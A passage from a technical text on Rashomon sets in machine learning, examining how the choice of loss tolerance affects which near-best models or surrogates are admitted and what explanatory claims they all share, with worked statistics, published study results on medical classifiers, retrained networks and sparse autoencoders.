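As a percentage, the census cut-off is about ten times looser than the others, yet there was still agreement on more than half the statements. Some of this agreement probably arises because the forests share trees. Suppose education raises a person's predicted income score by 0.02 in 900 of the trees and lowers it by 0.01 in the other 100. In a forest of 150 trees that includes all 100 of the trees that lower the score, the average effect is exactly zero. Any larger forest must therefore give education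 a positive effect. An analyst who considers only forests of more than 150 trees will find complete agreement on education at any tolerance, even though a tenth of the trees lower the score.

The study also searched only some of the forests with an error of at most 0.17, since trees outside the collection could form others. Adding those forests under the same absolute cut-off could only reduce the agreement, so 0.54 is at best an upper limit for random forests in general.

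### Agreement is not a test of correctness

In these cases, a tolerance that is too loose is easier to recognise than one that is too tight. When it is too loose, few statements remain, and the analyst can see that the explanation is nearly empty. A tolerance that is too tight produces a detailed ranking that looks just like a trustworthy one. Utility can't be used to distinguish the two rankings, because it measures the number of statements regardless of whether they are correct, and it is highest when the set contains only one model.

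The real datasets have no check like the symmetry in the five-network example. Nobody knows the correct ranking of inputs for the cheapest house, or for a COMPAS score whose formula is secret. In *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment*, Laberge (2024) describes this as a general problem for explanations of black-box models, because without a reference answer a practitioner has no systematic way to choose between contradictory explanations.

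We can conclude from these studies that particular claims depended on the cut-off, but not that 2% was the right cut-off for COMPAS or 0.17 for the census data. The claim about garage area fails if we accept an extra 200 dollars of error, and the claim about race fails if we accept an extra 2% of regularised loss. We can draw these conclusions without knowing the correct explanation, because each one concerns what the admitted models have in common.

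### Average agreement can stay flat

A much larger experiment seems at first to show that the tolerance hardly matters. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. They judged the networks by accuracy on test labels and applied ten tolerances, from 0.001 to 0.03 below the best accuracy in the group.

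Within a group, the researchers varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, the random dropout of units during training, or all three. To compare explanations, they took pairs of admitted networks that gave a case the same label. They listed the inputs with the highest attribution scores for each network, using cutoffs from the top 5% to the top 25%, and counted how many inputs the two lists shared.

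On the image datasets, the average overlap was almost the same at every tolerance. Apicella and colleagues conclude that the choice of tolerance has limited practical impact on the explanations for these datasets. That is reasonable for average overlap, but average overlap does not measure how many properties all the networks share. The average stays level if each new network resembles the others about as much as they resemble each other, even though each new network may lack something that all the earlier ones had in common.

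Their results on predictions illustrate the difference. They also measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two admitted networks give different labels. All the admitted networks agree on the remaining cases. Loosening the tolerance can only add networks from the same group to those already admitted, so ambiguity can only rise or stay level. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

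Ambiguity on CIFAR-10 levelled off at moderate tolerances. Apicella and colleagues suggest that a fairly small subset of networks already captures most of the disagreement. They may also have had few networks left to add. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points within a group. If accuracies are roughly normal, the best and worst of 100 networks differ by about five standard deviations, so a tolerance between 0.015 and 0.025 admits all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy varied even less, 0.01 to 0.015 is enough. Once every network is included, raising the tolerance doesn't change the set, so ambiguity must stay flat.

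The tabular results show again that the number of admitted models is a poor guide to what they share. On ISOLET, a dataset of recorded spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.7 points when the starting weights varied and about 1 point when the data order varied. Assuming normality as before, a tolerance of 0.03 admits about a quarter of the first group and two-thirds of the second. Across the tabular data, networks with different starting weights formed the smaller sets, yet they generally differed more in the labels they assigned and had less overlap in their explanations.

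The difference between kinds of randomness was weaker on images. Apicella and colleagues mention accidental overlap as a possible reason, since the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their members on average, however many inputs there are. They also suggest that image networks learn similar visual features from different starting points, which seems more promising. Their experiments cannot test this explanation because they used different kinds of network for tabular data and images.

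### From averages to unanimity

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure that comes closer to capturing what all the models share. For each feature, it computes the share of admitted models in which that feature is among the k most important. Explanation hackability is 1 minus the largest of these shares, so it is zero only if at least one feature is in the top k of every model. The name refers to how someone could exploit disagreement among the models by reporting whichever accurate model has the most convenient explanation.

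For a fixed collection of models, once loosening the tolerance has raised hackability above zero, loosening it further cannot bring hackability back to zero. Hackability may still fall if most of the added models share the leading feature.

Complete feature rankings can disagree widely even when the cut-off admits only a few models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. One feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and 11th in another, although the two models had nearly identical accuracy.

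An analyst can show how the range of explanations changes with the tolerance instead of choosing a single cut-off. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) does this for several tabular datasets by recording each feature's lowest and highest attribution at a series of tolerances. Because it samples models, the true ranges may be wider than those recorded.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) varies the number of models directly. It lists decision trees from best to worst, so admitting the best 100 amounts to setting the tolerance at the excess loss of the hundredth tree. To rank the features, it removes them one at a time and measures how much worse the best trees become. When only the best tree is considered, the increase in loss is the breaking tolerance of "the tree uses this feature".

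The study compared feature rankings from the best tree and from the best 100 trees with a ranking from 10,000 trees. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the "bank" dataset, τ was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. On "diabetes", it rose from 0.71 to 0.89. A likely reason for the best tree's poor match on "bank" is that a small tree uses few features. Removing a feature the tree does not use does not change its predictions, so it cannot rank the unused features against each other.

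With 100 trees, the rankings were much closer to those from 10,000, and τ was at least 0.7 on 17 datasets. An analyst who wants the overall order of importance may therefore not need the larger set. A claim about every tree still requires all 10,000, because a single contrary tree among the other 9,900 would refute it but hardly affect the ranking.

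## Setting the tolerance from validation error

Many of the cut-offs described so far were round numbers, and one came from the bend in a curve. The evaluation data provide a less arbitrary basis. Suppose one surrogate disagrees with the network on 20 of 200 inputs and another disagrees on 22. A fresh set of 200 inputs could easily reverse their order, so a tolerance that excludes the second surrogate makes the shared properties depend on which inputs happened to be sampled. This suggests setting the tolerance equal to the sampling error that comes from having a finite number of inputs, and treating two surrogates as equally good when they differ by no more than that.

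The same reasoning applies to models that predict labels. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* explains that when outcomes are noisy and the sample is finite, many relationships can fit the data almost equally well. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) explains that, as a result, a person's bail or loan decision may depend on which of several equally justified models somebody selected.

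### An exact interval around the best model

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, turned this principle into a procedure for medical image classifiers. They trained 50 models for each combination of five datasets and four network designs. Within each combination, the models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They measured loss as the error rate on recorded diagnoses, so their results concern accuracy.

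The procedure starts from the model with the lowest error. For breast ultrasound, the best ResNet50 model misclassified 4 of the 78 validation images, or 5.1%. The procedure then puts a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval around that error rate, using exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. The upper end, about 12.6%, is the true error rate at which four or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%.

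Lockfisch and colleagues then look for the smallest higher error rate whose interval doesn't overlap the best model's. With 16 errors, the lower end of the interval is still below 12.6%, the upper end of the best model's interval. With 17 errors it is about 13%, so the cut-off is 17/78, or 21.8%. They call this cut-off ε, but it is an absolute error rate. The tolerance is the difference between it and the best model's error rate, or 16.7 percentage points.

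The table shows their values for ResNet50. Each cell gives the validation figure first and the test figure second.

| Dataset | Images | Lowest error (%) | Cut-off (%) | Tolerance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 78 / 156 | 5.1 / 9.6 | 21.8 / 21.8 | 16.7 / 12.2 |
| Blood cells | 1,712 / 3,421 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.8 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 0.7 |
| Abdominal CT | 2,392 / 8,825 | 0.6 / 5.2 | 1.4 / 6.2 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
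| Retinal (OCT) scans | 10,832 / 1,000 | 2.0 / 9.1 | 2.6 / 13.1 | 0.6 / 4.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 234 / 500 | 17.9 / 16.8 | 22.6 / 19.9 | 4.7 / 3.1 |

The tolerance depends on the best model's error rate as well as the number of images. The abdominal CT test set is almost four times as large as the validation set, but its tolerance is slightly looser because the best model has a higher error rate on it. The X-ray tolerances look too tight for so few images. With 234 cases and an error of 17.9%, the tolerance should be about 10 points, but the reported value is 4.7, which fits if each of the five diagnoses per image counts as a separate case. Diagnoses on the same image are probably related, so the true noise floor is likely to be higher.

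Lockfisch and colleagues report that they could tell only two of the 1,000 models apart from the best in their group, both ConvNeXt models for abdominal CT. They counted the others as equal, although accuracy differed by up to 16 points among the ResNet50 models for breast ultrasound.

That count seems to rest on a lenient rule, under which a model counts as worse only if it exceeds the error cut-off on both the validation and the test images. For the GC ViT design on abdominal CT, the 50 models had an average test error of 8.4%, above the test cut-off of 8.2%. At least one model must have exceeded the cut-off on the test set, yet the paper reports no distinguishable model in that group. Using the test set alone would have excluded more than two models.

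Still, the validation ranking was hard to trust, because models that did well on the validation images often did worse than others on the test images, and vice versa. A tight tolerance on validation error would have selected models partly for luck.

The amount of agreement within a group of models varied widely. The 50 ConvNeXt models gave unanimous labels to all but 1.2% of the blood cell images, while the EfficientNetB2 models did so for only half of the breast ultrasound images. Even when every model in a group gave an image the same label, that label was sometimes wrong.

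### How the number of cases sets the tolerance

Under a normal approximation, if the best model has an error rate of 10% on 200 cases, its interval reaches up to 14.2%. A worse model's interval lies entirely above that point only once its error rate reaches 19.7%, so the tolerance is 9.7 points. With 10,000 cases, the best model's interval ends at 10.6% and the cut-off is 11.2%, so the tolerance is 1.2 points. The tolerance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

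The same calculation applies to surrogates if an "error" means giving a different label from the network's. A faithful surrogate has a low disagreement rate, which narrows the interval. At 1% disagreement on 10,000 inputs, the tolerance is 0.43 percentage points, which is 43% of the best loss. At 10% disagreement, the tolerance is only 12% of the best loss. A tolerance set at a fixed percentage of the best loss therefore cannot match the noise floor for surrogates of different quality.

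Requiring two intervals to separate is also stricter than testing whether two error rates differ. The interval method adds the two margins of error, whereas the test, for independent samples, uses the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 30% smaller. At 10% error, the test therefore needs a gap of 6.6 points rather than 9.7 with 200 cases, and 0.85 rather than 1.2 with 10,000. When two 95% intervals only just separate, the test's p-value is about 0.006, well below the usual 0.05. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is not a formal test and may miss small but real differences. They prefer it because practitioners can read it off a graph.

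### Comparing models on the same inputs

The intervals also don't account for every model in a group having classified the same images. If a scan is blurred, most of the models will get it wrong. A paired comparison removes these shared mistakes, which don't help determine which model is better.

McNemar's test compares two classifiers by counting only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the first model alone is right on b cases and the second alone is right on c. Their error rates then differ by (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of cases. If the models have the same true error rate, b and c will differ by more than 1.96 × √(b + c) about 5% of the time.

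If two surrogates each disagree with the network on about 10% of 10,000 inputs, and there are only 200 inputs on which exactly one of them matches the network, a difference of 28 between their disagreement counts is enough to tell them apart. That is 0.28 percentage points, less than a quarter of the 1.2 points needed for their intervals not to overlap.

Under this rule, the tolerance varies across surrogates. If the surrogates split on 1,000 inputs instead of 200, the gap has to reach 62 inputs, or 0.62 points. The rule can therefore exclude a surrogate that behaves much like the best one for a tiny excess loss, yet keep one that behaves very differently and has a larger excess loss. This helps anyone looking for contrary models, which often behave differently from the best one.

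Lockfisch and colleagues ran McNemar's test as a check, and it distinguished many more models from the best one than the interval method did. For ConvNeXt on abdominal CT, where the interval method set aside two models, only eight of the other 49 models (16.3%) were indistinguishable from the best on the validation images, and six (12.2%) on the test images. For ResNet50 on OCT, 18.4% were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. In some groups, almost all the models were indistinguishable from the best. For ConvNeXt on breast ultrasound, the figures were 100% on the validation images and 91.8% on the test images.

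They also compared every model with the first one they had trained, which they had used to choose the learning rate. They write that 85–100% of models were indistinguishable from it on the validation images, but their table lists 61.2% for ResNet50 on abdominal CT. On the test images, the lowest share was 34.7%.

These paired figures may exclude too many models. The best of 50 models on a given set of images is probably ahead partly by luck. Also, 49 tests at the 5% level would wrongly exclude two or three models on average, even if all the models were equal and the reference had been chosen in advance.

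The model confidence set, a procedure from econometrics, addresses this problem. It tests whether all the candidates are equally good. If the test rejects equality, the procedure drops the worst candidate and tests the rest again, stopping when it can no longer reject equality. In large samples, the remaining models include the best candidate with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The procedure accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons, but with too little data it keeps every candidate.

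### What an enlarged tolerance guarantees

These rules all test whether a difference is detectable. Fisher and colleagues start instead from what the analyst wants to learn, which can be any numerical feature of a model, such as the weight on income or the prediction for one person. The model in the class that would be best with unlimited data has some value of that feature. Their Proposition 7 gives a tolerance at which the admitted models' range of values is likely to contain that value.

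The proposition covers near-best models too. If ε is the tolerance the analyst would use with unlimited data, the tolerance to use on a sample of n cases is

ε′ = ε + 2B √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here B is the largest possible difference between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that is truly within ε has a value between the lowest and highest values among the models within ε′ on the sample. Setting ε to zero gives the guarantee for the best model in the class. The reference model must be fixed in advance or chosen on separate data.

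Suppose the loss counts disagreements with the network, so that B is 1, and δ is 0.05. For the best model alone, ε′ is 19.2 points with 200 cases and 2.7 points with 10,000. Both are roughly twice the tolerance from non-overlapping intervals, because the proposition makes almost no assumptions about the models or the data. Fisher and colleagues concede that its margin shrinks more slowly than the one from classical likelihood theory.

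By Proposition 7, if every surrogate within ε′ gives income a positive weight, we can be 95% confident that the best surrogate, the one we would choose with unlimited data, does too. This conclusion covers only that one surrogate. To extend it to all nearly-as-faithful surrogates, the analyst has to put a positive ε into the formula, and the proposition does not determine how large ε should be.

No method of choosing a tolerance removes the need for some such margin. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* cites *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect* (Monteiro Paes, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) as showing that the effect is unavoidable when people learn from finite data. A simple example illustrates this, though it is much weaker than the general result. Suppose two surrogates have different outputs on one input in a thousand. The chance that 1,000 random inputs include none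 of those is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the surrogates have the same loss on the sample, and no test on it can separate them.

*Epistemic Limits of Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Monteiro Paes, 2025) presents this as a limit on any test of whether one model outperforms another on average, and uses that limit to define the Rashomon set. Lockfisch and colleagues took their framework from the 2023 paper.

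Proposition 7 protects the range of one feature at a time. To capture every good model at once, the analyst needs a margin that depends on how many there are. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, which allows for unobserved variables, uses this one:

margin = (ℓmax − ℓmin) × √( ln(C/δ) / 2n )

Here ℓmin and ℓmax are the lowest and highest possible losses on one case, n is the number of cases, δ is again the accepted chance of failure, and C is any number at least as large as the number of good models in the population. The paper sets an absolute cut-off on the loss and adds this margin, plus the largest possible complexity penalty if the loss includes one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set of models that meet this wider cut-off on the sample contains every model that truly meets the original cut-off.

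The margin grows slowly with C, because the formula takes the logarithm of C. With a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the margin is 2.2 points for a thousand models, 3.4 points for a billion and about 12 points for 10¹²⁰. The safe choice for C is the total number of models in the class, but this can make the admitted set very large. In practice, the paper therefore estimates the number of good models from a separate part of the data, which gives a guarantee only for large samples.

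Enlarging the tolerance makes it safer to claim that all good models share a property. If every model in the enlarged set has the property, the truly good models very probably have it too. But the enlarged set may also contain models that are not good and scored well on the sample by chance, so finding a model without the property does not prove that good models disagree. *Doctor Rashomon* states that the enlarged set probably excludes all the models that miss the original cut-off. This cannot be true in general, because a model only slightly over the cut-off will usually fall within the added margin. To show that good models disagree, the analyst should subtract a margin from the tolerance instead. Fisher and colleagues derive such a bound, which requires a limit on the complexity of the model class.

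### A cut-off for one claim and a cut-off for all of them

For linear surrogates, the noise floor and the breaking tolerance have an exact relationship. In the credit-limit example with three inputs, the claims broke at tolerances between 0.010 and 0.576. Suppose the best weights were estimated from 30 observations, and the departures from the linear formula behave like independent normal noise with variance σ² = 0.05.

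Fisher and colleagues note that a classical interval for one feature of the best model, called a profile likelihood interval, is the range of that feature over a Rashomon set. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the tolerance is χ²/2n, where χ² is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, 3.841. For normal noise, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Multiplying by 2σ² converts the tolerance to mean squared error:

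ε = σ²χ²/n = 0.05 × 3.841 / 30 = 0.0064

All five claims break at tolerances above 0.0064, so all five survive. Comparing their breaking tolerances with 0.0064 amounts to running five ordinary significance tests. The standard error of a·ŵ is √(σ² aᵀA⁻¹a / n). Dividing a·ŵ by this standard error gives the test statistic, and its square is n/σ² times the breaking tolerance. Here n/σ² is 600. The claim "w₃ is positive" breaks at 0.010, so its squared test statistic is 6 and the statistic is about 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

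A 95% interval for one claim misses in 5% of samples. Across five claims, the chance that at least one interval misses may be as high as 25%. A joint cut-off limits that chance to 5% for all claims of this form together. It follows from asking how far the true best weights w\* are likely to be from the fitted weights ŵ. The excess loss of w\* on the sample is (w\* − ŵ)ᵀA(w\* − ŵ). Multiplied by n/σ², this has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each weight. The 95th percentile is 7.815, so

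ε = 0.05 × 7.815 / 30 = 0.013

| Claim | Breaking tolerance | Test statistic | Cut-off 0.0064 | Cut-off 0.013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₃ is positive | 0.010 | 2.4 | holds | fails |
| w₂ is positive | 0.0144 | 2.9 | holds | holds |
| w₁ exceeds w₂ | 0.016 | 3.1 | holds | holds |
| w₁ is positive | 0.130 | 8.8 | holds | holds |
| w₁ + w₂ is positive | 0.576 | 18.6 | holds | holds |

The choice between the cut-offs depends on when the analyst picks the claim. An analyst who decided before fitting anything to ask only whether age has a positive weight can use 0.0064. One who fits the surrogates and then reports whatever they all share is making many claims chosen after seeing the data, and needs the joint cut-off of 0.013. Believing only what all the surrogates share means choosing claims in this second way, so the joint cut-off suits it better.

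If the analyst wrote down exactly these five claims in advance, they can instead test each at the 1% level. This also limits the overall chance of a miss to 5% and gives an intermediate cut-off of 0.011, which still drops the claim about age. With more inputs, the gap between this cut-off and the joint one would be larger, because the joint cut-off grows with the number of weights. With 100 weights, the joint cut-off is 32 times the cut-off for a single claim.

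Both calculations assume that σ² is known to be 0.05. If the analyst had to estimate it from the same 30 observations, the joint cut-off would rise to about 0.015 and "w₂ is positive" would fail too. Both cut-offs compare surrogates on the same observations, so the losses are paired. If the analyst instead treated the two losses as coming from independent samples, differences of up to about 0.036 would count as ties, and only the last two claims would hold.

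### Why an undetected difference is not equality

The breast ultrasound data show a weakness of the principle. A model with 16 errors on 78 images counts as equal to one with four because there are too few images to rule out that the two are equally good, not because anyone has shown that they are. If the true error rates were 20% and 5%, a hospital would care about the difference.

Under an equivalence test, the analyst instead assumes that the models differ by at least some margin m and accepts them as equivalent only if the data rule that out. To do this, the analyst computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference in loss and checks that all of it lies between −m and m. Suppose two surrogates each disagree with the network on 10% of inputs, measured on independent samples. With 200 inputs each, the interval extends 4.9 percentage points on either side of zero, so the surrogates pass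 only if m is larger than that. With 10,000 inputs each, a margin of about 0.7 points is enough.

With fewer inputs, an overlap rule therefore admits more surrogates, while an equivalence test admits fewer. An analyst who wants to report that surrogates share nothing could get that result under an overlap rule by evaluating them on a small sample, but a small sample would not help under an equivalence test.

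But the equivalence test cannot supply the tolerance, because someone has to choose the margin m first. The margin is the largest difference in loss that counts as unimportant, which is the same thing as the tolerance. Once someone has a reason for a particular margin, the test shows whether the data are good enough to apply it.

### When the network can label any input

Sampling error is hard to avoid when the loss measures accuracy, because each additional case needs a recorded answer. Lockfisch and colleagues had 78 validation images for breast ultrasound, and a larger set would have needed more diagnoses. In a faithfulness study, the network supplies the labels, so an analyst who can run it can evaluate surrogates on thousands or millions of inputs and reduce the sampling error almost to zero.

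The network supplies labels but not realistic inputs, and invented inputs may differ from the cases people care about. With COMPAS, researchers had a fixed list of scores and could not get more. When the question is only about a fixed list, such as how a network scored last year's applicants, there is no sampling error, even with 30 applicants, because no wider population is involved.

If we can query the network freely and have enough realistic inputs, we can keep shrinking a tolerance set by sampling noise. The table shows the joint cut-off for the credit-limit example as the number of inputs grows. The last column gives the smallest weight on an input variable uncorrelated with the others that would count as positive in every admitted surrogate.

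| Inputs | Joint 95% cut-off | Smallest weight with an agreed sign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 0.00013 | 0.011 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00000013 | 0.0004 |

With three million validation inputs, the surrogates would all give the same sign to a weight about 1,700 times smaller than the one on income. Removing that weight's feature would raise the loss by less than a thousandth of one per cent. We could be statistically confident of the sign in the best linear surrogate, but it would almost certainly be irrelevant to understanding the network.

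*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* shows that more data lead to the true model, but this holds only if the class contains that model. A surrogate class normally doesn't contain the network, so the few surrogates left can agree by accident. Suppose a network's output is income plus 1.001 times spending, with the two inputs uncorrelated and standardised, and the analyst allows only surrogates that use one input. The best surrogate uses spending and has a loss of 1, while the best one that uses income has a loss of 1.002. If the inputs are normally distributed, a paired comparison needs about four million data points to detect that difference.

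An analyst with 10,000 inputs will therefore usually keep both surrogates and conclude that neither income nor spending is indispensable. With 40 million inputs, the same rule will almost always exclude the surrogate that uses income, and every remaining surrogate will use spending. Only the number of inputs differs between the two cases, since the network is the same and relies on income and spending almost equally. Sampling noise is a good reason not to set the tolerance below the smallest difference the data can resolve, but it isn't a reason to set the tolerance equal to that difference.

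## Setting the tolerance from variation between training runs

Evaluating surrogates on more inputs removes sampling error but not the variation from training. A small network starts from random weights, so training it again with a new random seed gives a different surrogate with a different loss. An analyst who happened to use that seed would have reported that surrogate instead. This suggests another noise floor, which an analyst can measure by training the same kind of surrogate on the same target network many times and changing only the seed. The analyst can then ignore differences in loss no larger than the differences between these runs.

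With few inputs, we ignore such differences because sampling error keeps us from knowing which of two surrogates is more faithful. With millions of inputs, the one with the lower loss is more faithful, but there can still be a reason to ignore the difference. If two runs of the same procedure often differ by that much, a claim that depends on excluding the worse surrogate also depends on the seed.

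### Range, standard deviation or quantile

The analyst measures the spread by training the surrogate with several seeds and evaluating every run on the same inputs. The target network, the surrogate's design, the training data and the settings stay fixed. Suppose surrogate A in the loan example was the best of ten small networks that use income and debt, and the ten losses were 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6 and 5.8. Training probably got stuck in the run with a loss of 5.8.

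The table shows three ways to calculate a tolerance from these losses, with and without the bad run. The claim "the model uses debt" stops holding at a tolerance of 0.5, and "the model uses income" stops holding at 1.0.

| Rule | All ten runs | Claims that hold | Without the worst run | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (worst loss minus best) | 1.8 | neither | 0.6 | income |
| One standard deviation | 0.52 | income | 0.18 | income and debt |
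| Smallest gap that admits 90% of runs | 0.6 | income | 0.6 | income |

A single bad run can greatly widen the range of losses, and the range also grows with the number of runs. If losses are normally distributed, the range averages 3.1 standard deviations with ten runs and 5.0 with 100. An analyst with more computing time would therefore get a looser tolerance for the same surrogate and the same network.

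The standard deviation has the opposite problem. A tolerance of one standard deviation above the best run admits about three of ten runs but only about eight of 100. This is because the standard deviation measures spread around the average run, and the best of 100 runs is further below the average than the best of ten.

The 90% quantile is the better choice. It directly sets the share of ordinary runs that count as equally good, a single failed run has little effect on it, and the highest loss it allows settles at one value as the number of runs grows. It needs a fair number of runs, though, because with ten it depends entirely on the ninth-best run. Apicella and colleagues checked a related figure by resampling smaller groups from their groups of 100 networks. The share of networks within a given tolerance typically differed from the share in the full group by 14 percentage points with ten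 networks and by about 3 with 50.

All three rules depend on the training procedure as much as on the problem. Least squares returns the same linear surrogate every time, so the spread is zero even when many other weights are almost as faithful. Counting the best of 20 restarts as one run also gives a smaller spread. Like sampling error, variation between seeds gives a lower limit for the tolerance, but that limit can be far too low to be useful.

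### Retraining the surrogate and retraining the network

The target network also came from a random training run, so an analyst could retrain it and measure how much its outputs change. This variation between networks matters for claims about what networks trained on the task have in common, while claims about the target network itself depend on the variation between its surrogates.

Suppose retraining the loan network gives the four applicants scores of 14, 16, 34 and 36 instead of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The mean squared difference between the two networks is 16, so a perfect copy of the retrained network has a loss of 16 against the original, which is 12 more than surrogate A's. If the analyst sets the tolerance at 12 to allow for this variation, the Rashomon set can include that copy, even though it reproduces a different network from the one being explained. A tolerance of 1 is already enough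 for the set to stop supporting the claim that the model uses income.

For a claim about networks trained on the task in general, it is better to fit surrogates to each retrained network separately, with a small tolerance, and keep the statements that hold in every resulting set of surrogates. Each surrogate admitted this way closely imitates a real network, whereas a single large tolerance around the original network would also admit surrogates that imitate none of the trained networks closely.

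Retrained networks can differ much more in their outputs than in their accuracy, so the difference in outputs has to be measured directly. The CIFAR-10 networks that Apicella and colleagues trained all got about 86% of images right, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. But two networks that each get 14% wrong can disagree on as many as 28% of the images.

### Larger sets that disagree less

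Apicella and colleagues retrained networks rather than surrogates and judged them by accuracy, so their results concern what networks trained on the same task have in common. For each combination of five datasets and four batch sizes, they varied each of the three sources of randomness separately and then all three together. They trained 100 networks in each case, or 8,000 in total. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy within each group of 100, in percentage points. Where the standard deviation varied with batch size, the table gives the lowest and highest values.

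| What varied | ISOLET (spoken letters) | Handwritten digits | Waveform | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.6–1.8 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2 |
| Data order | 0.9–1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9–1.2 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.8–1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5–1.8 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |

On ISOLET, varying all three sources of variation at once gave about the same spread as varying the starting weights alone. If the sources acted independently, their variances would add up and the combined spread would be about 2.2 points. An analyst therefore has to vary them all in the same runs, rather than measure each one separately and add the variances.

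When accuracies vary more, fewer networks are close to the best one. On the handwritten digits, if accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a tolerance of one percentage point includes about 30 of the 100 networks with different starting weights and about 80 of those with different data orders. But as on the other tabular datasets, the networks in the smaller set generally disagreed more, in both labels and explanations.

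The image datasets show the same mismatch. Again assuming normality, about half of the Fashion-MNIST networks qualify at a tolerance of half a point, but only about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 networks do. Yet the Fashion-MNIST networks disagreed on far fewer test images than the CIFAR-10 networks did.

Within one group, loosening the tolerance still can't reduce the number of disputed cases. The finding concerns comparisons between groups, and it is a reason not to set the tolerance by the size of the set. On ISOLET, admitting 50 networks takes a tolerance of about 4 points when the starting weights vary and about 2.5 when only the data order varies. The 50 networks that began from the same weights are likely to agree more, and their agreement is weaker evidence. Anyone who reports that 50 models agree should say what differed between the runs, and should normally vary the starting weights.

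On several datasets, disagreement was also concentrated in a minority of test cases, and nearly all the networks within three points of the best agreed on the label for most cases. A claim about one applicant or one image may therefore hold across a set of networks that disagree a lot overall.

### More training data

If disagreement comes partly from limited training data, more data should reduce it. Poiret and colleagues tested this by training three model types per dataset, such as naive Bayes and boosted trees, on samples that doubled in size, starting at 16 cases. They compared each model's feature importances with a consensus, the average importances across the models at the largest sample size.

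Agreement with the consensus rose with sample size on three of the five datasets, with rank correlations of 0.77 for COMPAS, 0.86 for diabetes and 0.88 for heart disease. It showed no clear trend on the German credit data or on a small student dataset. With fewer than 128 cases, explanations varied a lot depending on which cases the model was trained on.

Part of this trend would probably appear even if the models never came to agree. The consensus is an average of the models' final explanations, and the larger samples contain most of the cases behind those explanations. Each model's explanation therefore moves towards the consensus as it moves towards its own final version. The researchers also picked the three best types of model on each dataset instead of applying a fixed tolerance, so the differences in loss between the models may have changed as the samples grew.

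In the German credit results, the same model trained on different small samples gave similar explanations even though it predicted poorly. Agreement fell as the amount of data increased, then rose again. High agreement between training runs therefore doesn't by itself show that the models have learned much.

Poiret and colleagues compared types of model rather than random seeds, and included no neural networks. Apicella and colleagues cite that study but keep each training set at one size. Sparse autoencoders provide a closer test of whether more data makes models trained from different seeds agree.

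### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer of a network. It rebuilds the layer's activations (the numbers the layer passes on) by adding a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. The autoencoder's faithfulness loss is its reconstruction error, though researchers often report explained variance, the R² of the reconstruction, instead.

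Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2. The runs differed only in their starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if one of that run's features pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These shares depend on the similarity threshold as well as the starting weights, since fewer features count as reappearing under a stricter threshold.

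They also varied the amount of training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so more data reduced the disagreement between seeds here but did not remove it.

The problem can be worse in larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that a 131,000-feature autoencoder trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of its features across seeds.

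Training runs can learn very different features and still have similar losses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the seed, though it compared only two seeds, and each seed also changed the data used for training and evaluation. If losses barely vary, a tolerance set from their spread will be very tight. It will still admit most of the runs, because the analyst chose it to do so, but those runs may share only some of their features. Setting the tolerance this way does ensure that a claim fails if it is false of a typical run.

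The most reproducible autoencoder may not be the most faithful. In the GPT-2 study, an older design that penalises large activations had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones. It explained 83.3% of the variance, while the main design, which keeps only the 64 largest activations, explained 89.2% at similar sparsity, so the older design's loss is about 55% higher. A tolerance based on variation between seeds of the main design would probably exclude the older one.

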